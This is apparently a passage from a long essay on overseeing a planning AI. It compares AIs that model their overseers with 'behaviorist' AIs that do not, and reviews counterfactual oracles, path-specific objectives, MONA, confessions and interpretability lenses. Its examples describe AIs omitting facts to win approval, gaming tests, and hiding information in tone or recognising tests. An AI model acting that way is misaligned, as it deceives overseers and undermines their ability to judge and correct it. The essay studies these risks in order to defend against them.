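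The AI may fail to warn overseers that they are making a mistake, even when it has the relevant facts. It might know from water samples that silt is blocking the pipe, but not that the pipe is the reason for the order. Stating the purpose of an order helps, because the AI can then check whether the plan would achieve it, but people often have purposes they don't think to state. Arbital adds that an AI that notices such a mistake should usually warn the user rather than act on its own guess about what the user would have said.

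Finally, overseers lose *forecasts of how people will respond*, and without them a plan can fail even if the overseers understand it perfectly. When the lake closes, boat owners may carry mussels to the next lake on their hulls. An approved rule about how many people swim in warm weather won't predict that, so nobody will foresee it unless the overseers do.

Climbing the hierarchy has dangers besides making manipulation easier. Arbital warns of a "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", in which the AI interprets people correctly so often that people stop checking. That might be reasonable at 99.999999% accuracy, but people may be tempted to do it at 99%. Even a warning could be harmful if the AI works out what a much smarter version of the user would want and suggests that the actual user stare at a glowing spiral for two minutes. An AI lower in the hierarchy is tedious because it keeps asking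 questions such as whether swimmers should survive, but its overseers are unlikely to stop checking its work.

### One tunnel, two explanations

Suppose an AI designs a tram tunnel under a river for the new city, and an engineer, a finance officer and a councillor must approve it. Two versions of the AI propose the same tunnel. One models the three approvers and tries to inform them, while the other knows nothing about them and fills in a standard form.

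| Fact about the tunnel | AI that models the reviewers | AI that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Houses above it will sink by up to 12 mm | Tells the councillor that this could crack plaster but won't endanger the houses | "Maximum settlement: 12 mm" |
| The pumps have six hours of backup power | Tells the engineer, who is new to the city, that the last power cut lasted nine hours | Gives the six hours on page 140 and the power cut on page 212 |
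| It will close for five weeks every summer | Notices that the finance officer's budget assumes fares all year | Lists the dates |
| Building it will close the market street for two years | Predicts that traders will block the work and suggests closing half the street at a time | Gives the length and duration of the closure |

The standard form contains no false statements, but the reviewers have to work out why each figure matters, and they might never connect page 140 with page 212. The form also omits the traders' protest, because the AI didn't foresee it.

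Everything in the middle column that helps the reviewers would also help an AI that wanted their approval. Such an AI could leave out the nine-hour power cut because it predicts the engineer won't ask about it. It could say nothing about the finance officer's mistake, since his budget makes the tunnel look affordable. It could even have chosen pumps with too little backup power because it knew this engineer tends to overlook pumps. The AI that fills in the form can't do any of this, and would write the same report whatever the reviewers thought of tunnels. Whoever designed the form could still slant it, for instance by leaving out a heading for power failures.

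As a rough illustration, suppose the report contains 400 facts, six of which matter to the reviewers' decision, and they have time to read 40. An AI that models the reviewers can put all six in the first 40 if it wants to inform them, or omit all six if it wants their approval. If the form arranges facts in an order unrelated to their importance, the reviewers will see an average of 0.6 important facts, and 53% of the time they will see none.

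By this measure, an ignorant AI informs hurried reviewers little better than a manipulative one does. But reviewers can make up for the ignorant AI's report by reading more of it. Ten reviewers who each read a different 40 facts would find all six, whereas reading more of the manipulative AI's report would not reveal facts it had left out. In this example, the AI's ignorance protects reviewers who can read everything, but does little for those who wanted an explanation because they couldn't.

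### Evidence from teachers and students

Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, measured how much explanations improve when the explainer models the listener. A teacher language model explained questions to a weaker student model. The questions in the main test required several facts and a little reasoning. The student got 58% right using its own explanations and 63% when it used the teacher's explanation for every question.

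The researchers then limited how many questions the teacher could explain, so that it had to choose. They showed it a few examples of the student's answers with and without help. For each new question, the teacher used these to predict two things: the student's confidence in the right answer without an explanation (c_pre) and with one (c_post). It then explained the questions with the largest expected gain:

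expected gain = c_post − c_pre

Explaining a fifth of the questions in this order improved the student's accuracy by up to 7 points. Accuracy reached 71% when the teacher explained two-fifths of the questions, compared with 63% when it explained all of them. Because the teacher sometimes made mistakes, explaining more questions eventually lowered the student's accuracy.

That version of the ranking relied on knowing the right answers. When the teacher had to treat its own answers as correct, explaining a fifth of the questions gained at most 2 points, or 5 points with a much stronger teacher. Overseers of a superhuman planner would also have no answer key to give it.

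Tailoring the wording to the student helped less than choosing which questions to explain. The researchers showed the teacher human explanations that had corrected this student's mistakes, and it wrote new ones based on them. Accuracy rose by about 2 points, and even with a stronger teacher the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). If the same holds for people, overseers of an AI that doesn't model them lose more because it doesn't know what to explain than because it doesn't know how to phrase it.

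Overseers can partly make up for that loss by telling the AI what they are unsure about. When Saha and colleagues ranked questions using the student's actual confidence instead of the teacher's predictions, the student reached 76% accuracy with explanations for a fifth of the questions. This is an upper limit, because the ranking used the right answers and the student had to read each explanation before reporting how much it helped. Still, it suggests that a listener's own report can be more useful than an imperfect model of the listener.

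The researchers also reversed the ranking, so that the teacher used the same model of the student that had made it useful to pick out the questions where it expected to help least or do most harm, and explained those first. Once it had explained 60% of the questions, the student did no better than chance. In a separate test, a teacher that imitated explanations containing false facts lowered the student's accuracy by only 2 points compared with an honest one. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the larger drop came from choosing what to explain.

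The students in the experiment were language models, and people might respond differently. The teacher models are also several generations old. Saha and colleagues hoped that stronger models would be better at personalising their explanations. If so, students would lose more from a teacher's ignorance of them than the results suggest.

### How much must a useful AI know about what people want?

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, argued in response to Kumar and Garrabrant that avoiding human models necessarily makes an AI perform much worse. He considered all the ways an AI might behave and counted the information needed to pick out the behaviour people want. Each *bit* of information halves the possibilities, so if an AI could choose among about a million plans for the lake, ten bits would leave about a thousand, and twenty bits would leave one.

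On this view, the most useful AI systems are those that obtain the most bits of information about what people want and interpret them correctly. The instruction "Prefer plans with a low impact" supplies only a few bits. Shah worried that an impact rule strict enough to prevent every catastrophe would probably produce an AI that never did anything. An AI that knows in detail what people want understands them well, so it has a human model, perhaps an implicit one. He expected an AI without that knowledge to hit artificial limits, and compared the Siri of the time with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

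Shah is right that the information has to come from somewhere, but not all of it has to come from a model of people's minds. "Kill no more than 5% of the clams" rules out many plans and gives the AI some information about its overseers' values, but no way to predict which report will persuade them. Overseers can supply information like this by writing requirements, answering questions and rejecting plans. Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal depends on people, or systems that don't model people, turning useful tasks into precise ones in this way. This takes more human labour as the number of requirements grows, and the AI can't suggest the ones that people forget.

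Shah also argued that if a less restricted AI is more useful, someone will probably build it unless the whole world agrees not to. The restricted AI would then matter mainly if its developers were far enough ahead to take some decisive action that stopped everyone else. But the AI would have to plan that action without considering how society would respond. Shah concluded that people would have to come up with the strategy themselves and use the AI for narrow "superpowers", such as a powerful new technology. He thought this would be particularly difficult, but said he had only intuition to support that view.

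In the same discussion, Rob Bensinger defended the proposal with a more modest aim, to make the task as easy as possible for the first people to build a very capable AI, who will be short of time and have almost no experience with such systems. Being able to align a system with one set of abilities doesn't mean being able to align one with stronger or more varied abilities. An AI could reason well enough to do software engineering or theoretical physics without matching people at everything. Bensinger explains why developers might accept a less useful system at first, but not how they would stop others from building a more useful one, which was Shah's concern.

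Shah and Garrabrant identified another possible loss two years later, in a conversation published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). People can train an AI on its results alone, or they can also give it feedback on how it reasons, which teaches it something about them. Shah guessed that such feedback might give a physics AI ten times as much information about humans, though he said he had made up the number. It would make little difference to a sales AI, because the task already involves so much information about people. Overseers who want a physics AI to stay ignorant of them may therefore have to let it work out how to reason by itself, which may make its reasoning stranger and harder to follow.

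Garrabrant and Shah disagreed about which risk was worse. Garrabrant wanted researchers to study both because he wasn't satisfied with any existing plan. Shah thought the approach with human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to work. He granted that an AI restricted to science might be safer while it was only somewhat smarter than people, but it worried him more if it was much smarter. If it wanted resources, it would have a reason to study the outside world and could learn about people very quickly. It might then act against them without ever having learned to want what they want.

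Shah and the audience discussed the claim about strategy. Ben Pace thought that someone who had invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could have used advanced technology to gain great influence, perhaps ethically, by providing enough value to others. Shah doubted that this would be easy for anyone who wasn't already a major power. Another participant, Joe Collman, pointed out that taking control of the world wouldn't make AI safe afterwards. An AI that knew only physics could supply the technology but couldn't otherwise help with these problems.

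### Making a burrito

Arguing with Yudkowsky on Arbital in 2015, Christiano said he didn't see how an AI could carry out instructions unless it could make good predictions about the person who gave them. An order to do no harm, for instance, seemed to him to require predicting what the user would call harm.

Yudkowsky replied that a cautious, low-impact AI could make a burrito even if it couldn't predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. He thought this was plausibly a lot easier than predicting people fully, though still not easy. To keep its impact low, the AI would avoid some effects that nobody minded and ask for some checks that nobody needed. Yudkowsky accepted both drawbacks.

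His claim is limited, because the AI still has to know what counts as a burrito, and people decided that. Arbital lists the related problem of drawing a simple boundary around example burritos that includes as little else as possible. An AI that could do this would stick to familiar ingredients without needing to know why people eat them. But it would not know that this customer is allergic to beans unless someone told it.

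Christiano remained sceptical that this was an easier problem. He also thought mistakes in predicting people would mostly be harmless. An AI needs only a weak model of its user to predict that she won't give instructions that lead to her own death. Such a model could prevent the worst outcomes even if it often got her other wishes slightly wrong. He therefore thought that making her supply every short-term objective herself added relatively little safety.

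Yudkowsky (2015) answered that small errors could add up. Suppose an overseer has a 1% chance of saying something important, such as "stop and check the fish", in each round of instructions. The best guess for any single round is that she won't say it. An AI that always acted on its best guess would get through a hundred rounds without stopping, although there is about a 63% chance that she would have spoken up at least once. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that leaving the remark out for so long would itself be a bad prediction. An AI could avoid this particular error by including unlikely remarks about as often as she would make them, but it would still need to know that she might make them.

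Each argument is persuasive for a different kind of task. Examples and a report of large effects may be enough for making a burrito, which has familiar ingredients and few effects outside the kitchen. Christiano's objection is strongest for orders like "improve the lake", where there are no examples to copy and whether an effect counts as an improvement depends on what people want from the lake. Arbital itself calls the behaviorist restriction "very severe", even for the orders people give a task-directed AI.

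### The tasks that remain

Overseers lose least from the restriction when an experiment or a proof can show whether the AI has succeeded. Theorem-proving and materials design are promising examples. In the conversation Bensinger published, Shah gave AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of superhuman scientific work done without a model of people. Garrabrant hoped that such systems might also lead to reliable brain-scanning technology, though he didn't know how to get there. Overseers would still have to decide what to do with the results. As Kumar and Garrabrant admit, an AI that has mastered theorem-proving or atomic-scale manufacturing doesn't obviously make the future better.

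For the lake and the tunnel, overseers could keep part of the benefit. The AI could model the water and the concrete, while people supplied the requirements, a list of the side effects that matter, and forecasts of what boat owners or traders will do. If those forecasts were poor, the plan would be too. The overseers would also need enough staff to read a long report that wasn't tailored to its readers.

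An AI that doesn't model people could do little of the work in tasks whose success depends on how people react, such as negotiating a treaty or running an evacuation. Shah would prefer developers to direct AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing anyway. But few developers may choose an AI that can't do most of what their customers want. Christiano commented on Arbital's entry on behaviorist AI that it "would be shocking" if people gave up so much usefulness for safety.

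## Can an AI understand its overseers without choosing explanations for their effect?

Developers might be able to let an AI keep using its model of its overseers to work out what they need to know, as long as the AI gains nothing by winning the overseers' approval. Researchers have proposed several ways to break the link between approval and reward, but giving an AI a reason to inform people is harder than removing its reason to persuade them.

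### Paying for information

An overseer who rewards an AI for its actions needs to know enough about them to judge them. Christiano calls the task of getting the AI to supply this information *informed oversight*, and Arbital describes it as a serious obstacle to the approval-based systems he favours. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) includes it among eight research areas for keeping capable systems aligned with their operators' interests.

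Christiano suggested rewarding the report as well as the action. As Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, describes the idea, the AI picks an action and an explanation together to maximise a sum:

reward = overseer's rating of the action + informativeness of the explanation

Rewarding informativeness may not be enough when a good explanation lowers the rating. Suppose the overseers would give the lake chemical 9 points if they didn't know about the clams and 4 if they did. If a full explanation gets 3 points for informativeness and a selective one gets 1, the AI gets 7 points in total for mentioning the clams and 10 for leaving them out. Tripling the points for informativeness reverses the order, to 13 against 12. But someone has to measure informativeness, and overseers who have never thought about clams may give the selective explanation full marks, in which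 case no multiplier would make the full one score higher.

### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed rewarding an AI only for answers that people never see. Their *counterfactual oracle* is an AI that can do nothing except answer questions, and it works like this:

1. People ask for a number, F, such as the share of clams that will die.
2. The AI gives an answer, o.
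3. Usually, the AI is switched off with no reward, and only then do people read the answer.
4. Occasionally, at random, the answer stays hidden from everyone. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and gives the AI a reward that is higher the closer o was to it, such as −(F − o)².

The AI's answer can affect its reward only in the fourth case, where no one reads it. Its best strategy is therefore to report the average value it expects F to have in that case. The AI may be able to predict exactly which figure would reassure the engineer, but giving her that figure wouldn't increase its reward. This would also deal with the earlier example in which the AI's prediction of a patient's death drives him to suicide, because a forecast he never reads can't have that effect.

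Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Investors and customers reacted to published forecasts, so a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, an AI rewarded for accurate published forecasts would do best to predict 10.5, because the company would then make exactly 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6, and the company makes 7.8. In the experiment, the oracle's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

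This method limits overseers to questions whose answers a machine can later check, and the machine must be hard to manipulate. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors try the treatment when the answer stays hidden. They also warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after the first answer has been hidden, because the first oracle might predict this and base its answer on a world where people read the second oracle's answer.

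The first of these conditions is hard to combine with plan approval. If nobody reads the AI's forecast for the lake, someone has to treat the lake without the information that approval was supposed to depend on. Overseers could instead commit to treating a few small ponds regardless of the forecast, and train the oracle on those. They would get honest estimates about clams in ponds but no explanation, because an explanation is useful only to a reader, and the oracle would have no incentive to report anything they didn't ask about.

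Later work has refined the design. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents it as two linked copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the AI has no incentive to influence the first. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), answers go unread only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning. Overseers no longer have to discard real answers, but the quality of those answers depends on the quality of the imagined world.

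Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a *low-bandwidth oracle*, whose answers people do read but which must choose from a short list that people consider safe. If the overseers wrote 32 possible warnings about the lake, the AI could pick the most important one and would have little room for rhetoric, but it couldn't give a warning that no one had thought to write. Two such answers allow 1,024 combinations, and messages that are harmless separately may be harmful together. This oracle's reward may also depend on people's subjective judgement of how things turned out. In that case, the AI is again trained partly on approval, and the overseers are protected mainly by how short the list is.

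### No credit for changing minds

Another option is to let people read everything but give the AI no credit for what happens as a result of their reading it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed this using causal diagrams, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. At the lake, two routes lead from the AI's choices to its score:

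- plan → state of the lake → score
- explanation → overseers' beliefs → approval → state of the lake → score

An AI can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its score. The overseers' beliefs lie on the second path, so an ordinary AI has a reason to manipulate them. The researchers call these beliefs a *delicate* part of the world, meaning that it is hard to say what state they should be in and that deliberately changing them can easily do harm.

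Their method cuts the path when the AI calculates its score:

1. The designers choose a default action, such as sending the overseers a standard form.
2. The AI predicts what the overseers would believe after reading that form.
3. It scores each of its options as if the overseers held those beliefs, whatever it actually tells them.
4. It takes the option with the highest score.

Suppose the treatment is worth 10 points if it goes ahead. A frank explanation has a 40% chance of winning approval, a selective one 90%, and the standard form 50%.

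| Explanation | Ordinary expected score | Score with beliefs held at the default |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 4 | 5 |
| Selective | 9 | 5 |

The AI no longer prefers the selective account, but it doesn't prefer the other one either, and might choose between them at random. The method is better suited to choosing the plan, since a plan can't score higher by appealing to the overseers' blind spots. The explanation needs a separate standard. If developers judge it by the overseers' reaction, they give the AI back its incentive to choose explanations for their effect.

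Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrated the difference with a simulated agent fetching an ice cream. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent shoves the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained on the new objective takes the long one. When the researchers made that agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short path. It adapted to what had happened but never shoved anyone to get the reward.

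They also simulated a service that recommends articles to ten types of user, whose tastes shift towards whatever they are shown. Removing the incentive to change those tastes slowed the shift without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, and added less than 15% to the training time. The tastes still shifted, though, as they did to some extent even when the recommendations were random. The method is safe only if the delicate thing is *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. People's beliefs about a plan they can't evaluate may not be stable, and an explanation chosen without regard to its effect can still leave them badly misinformed.

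The calculation is also difficult. Designers can't measure effects along a single path over several steps through experiments alone, so they need a simulation or further assumptions. Beliefs are also hard to observe, and the AI needs a good model of its overseers to predict what they would have believed by default. The design therefore relies on the AI having knowledge that a behaviorist AI would lack, and using it only for this calculation.

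### Approval before the outcome

Christiano's approval-directed systems keep approval as the reward but restrict how the AI can pursue it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an AI to maximise the reward for its current action plus the rewards it can expect later. It can therefore learn to set things up now for a payoff several steps away. MONA counts only two quantities, both settled at the current step:

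reward = immediate reward + overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be

The overseer makes the forecast without seeing what the action leads to. The AI can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, using the same rewards for both. The first two used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

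| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Tests so simple that bad programs passed | Lower training scores but better programs |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that hinted at nationality | Decisions about as good as possible without nationality |
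| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | One box blocks the camera, and both go into the hole | One box goes into the hole |

The loan task is the closest to explaining a plan. In the artificial data, the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality and matched their finances only 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the summaries were almost never penalised, but they described the same finances more doubtfully for an English teacher than for a Welsh one. The decision step had learned to use this difference in tone. Every statement in such a summary could be true, and a person checking the statements would probably miss the information carried by the tone.

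The benefit depends on keeping outcomes out of the overseer's forecast. When the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary, the hints reappeared. A similar problem can arise when better-informed people make the forecast. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score, and lead the overseer to approve the summary without knowing why it would do well.

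For overseers, MONA's main benefit is that the AI gains nothing today from approval it might win next month, so it has no incentive to lower their guard with a dozen harmless requests, as the AI in Soares's story does. But a misleading explanation can win approval in a single step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say the AI still has an incentive to make a human rater think an action will turn out well, and that letting it argue for its action before the rating can make this kind of cheating more likely. The earlier calculation, in which an AI chooses the most convincing of 50 explanations, also involves a single step, so MONA would not change its results.

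The researchers recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, which may severely limit a superhuman planner. An AI trained with MONA would also probably never learn a move like the one the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its winning match against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took that move for a blunder, and no overseer would have approved it in advance. The researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because developers can usually still detect when those systems cheat.

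### A reward for owning up

If approval of the plan and the reward for the report encourage different behavior, developers can separate the two completely. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a request, it is asked for a *confession*, in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

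In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the letter and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but some of the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had tried to alternate the lengths and failed.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the probability that it broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. The wording suggests this is a share of all answers, including those with nothing to confess, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed could be much higher. It would be about a tenth if the model misbehaved in 44 of every 100 answers, and two-fifths if it misbehaved in 11. OpenAI says that nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

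The reward model usually has no answer key either, since developers who knew an answer broke the rules could penalise it directly without needing a confession. OpenAI's researchers rely on the assumption that an honest account backed by evidence is easier to produce than an invented one that would fool the grader. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), they compare a confession to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in and keep the reward it got by cheating.

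They tested the assumption fairly hard by having a weak model grade both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the grader in its answers, which the weak grader scored higher as a stronger grader scored them lower. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its failures. This is good evidence that a grader can be too weak to judge the work and still strong enough to reward accurate confessions about it.

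OpenAI's work on confessions is weaker evidence about a superhuman planner. A grader can check a claim about word counts against the letter, but it has no way to check a claim about clams in twenty years' time. If the grader rewards whatever looks honest, training might produce another human simulator, which reports the faults a grader would expect to find. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

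The incentive to seek approval can also return after training. Overseers who read "this plan will kill a third of the clams" will probably refuse the plan, so an AI that wants its plan to go ahead has a reason to hide the fact, even if no grader ever penalised a confession. Developers may also prefer the version of a model that confesses less, since it looks better behaved, but those who want honest confessions have to accept reading a lot of them. Keeping the two rewards separate addresses neither problem.

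### A second system to ask

Confessions come from the same network that does the work, so training it to confess could also change how it does the work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters that developers can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the main model answers, so training it can't alter the answers. The reporter can still use the main model's internal knowledge, because it runs on the same network with the adapter switched on. The paper also describes earlier research in which models trained to admit factual mistakes went on to admit to hidden goals.

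Yudkowsky's fictional list of principles for a limited AI goes further and separates the systems themselves. One part searches for a plan, looking only a day ahead, for example. A second part answers yes or no to a question such as "Does this plan have effects over the next year?" The second part must not use the same algorithm as the planner, and its answers must not guide the planner's search. It can safely be somewhat more capable than the planner because it can only flag a plan.

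The list describes an AI explaining an inscrutable plan as a system sending people a string of words in order to put their brains into a state defined as "understanding", and advises avoiding this if at all possible. It instead recommends plans whose parts already have short descriptions in the operators' own concepts, which an operator could read without the planner's help.

A one-word answer leaves little room for persuasion, and sometimes it is all overseers need. Christiano and colleagues note that people who learn that a camera isn't showing what is really in a vault can reject the AI's plan without knowing how anyone tampered with the camera. But a yes-or-no answer can't tell overseers which of two acceptable plans is better. The system that gives these answers also has to be trained, and if people train it on their own answers, it may learn to repeat their mistakes.

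The rule that answers must not guide the search is also easy to break by accident. If overseers send each rejected plan back for revision until the questioner clears it, they select for plans that get past the questioner, just as they select for convincing explanations when they keep asking for a better one.

### Reading instead of asking

An AI can't word an explanation for its effect if nobody asks it for one. Researchers who study *interpretability* try to read a model's internal activity directly. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method called the *Jacobian lens*. A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each layer, the lens measures how a small change in the model's activity there would change its activity at the final layer, where it picks its words:

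J = average of ∂(final activity) / ∂(activity at this layer)

The average covers a thousand samples of text and includes effects on the next word and later ones. Applying J to the model's activity at a given moment produces a ranked list of words the model is inclined to output, whether or not it does. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five after an instruction to "introspect deeply", the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the instruction nor the answer.

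Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to audit models. In safety tests, it picked up words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" that the model had not written. In a model trained to write malicious code, it found "secretly" and "trick". The lens sometimes found "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised a test. Suppressing that recognition could bring out hidden harmful behaviour. Overseers who test an AI's honesty on deliberately bad plans could use the lens to check whether the AI has recognised the test.

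The lens gives overseers isolated words, though, when they need full sentences. A list containing "clams" and "dead" would prompt them to ask about the clams, but it wouldn't tell them how many will die, or whether the AI had considered the possibility and ruled it out. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. It also can't read most of a model's processing. According to Anthropic, when researchers blocked the part that the lens reads, Claude lost its more advanced abilities but still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts. A plan that depended on deliberate reasoning about the overseers would therefore probably leave traces, whereas a persuasive habit picked up in training might not. Readings of a model's internals can also miss important information, as when a probe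 failed to detect wrong programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

Nobody has to reward a lens reading, so approval has no direct influence on it, but the paper's final experiment shows an indirect one. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour in uninterrupted conversations improved, although they never trained that behaviour, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" began to appear in its internal activity. Most of the improvement went away when they suppressed those words, so the change in internal activity was real, and in this case welcome. But it came from training the model on what it would say if asked, which is also what developers do when they reward explanations that overseers like. A model trained to describe its plans reassuringly might come to have reassuring words in its internal activity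 too, and overseers who used the lens to check its explanations could find the same reassurance there.
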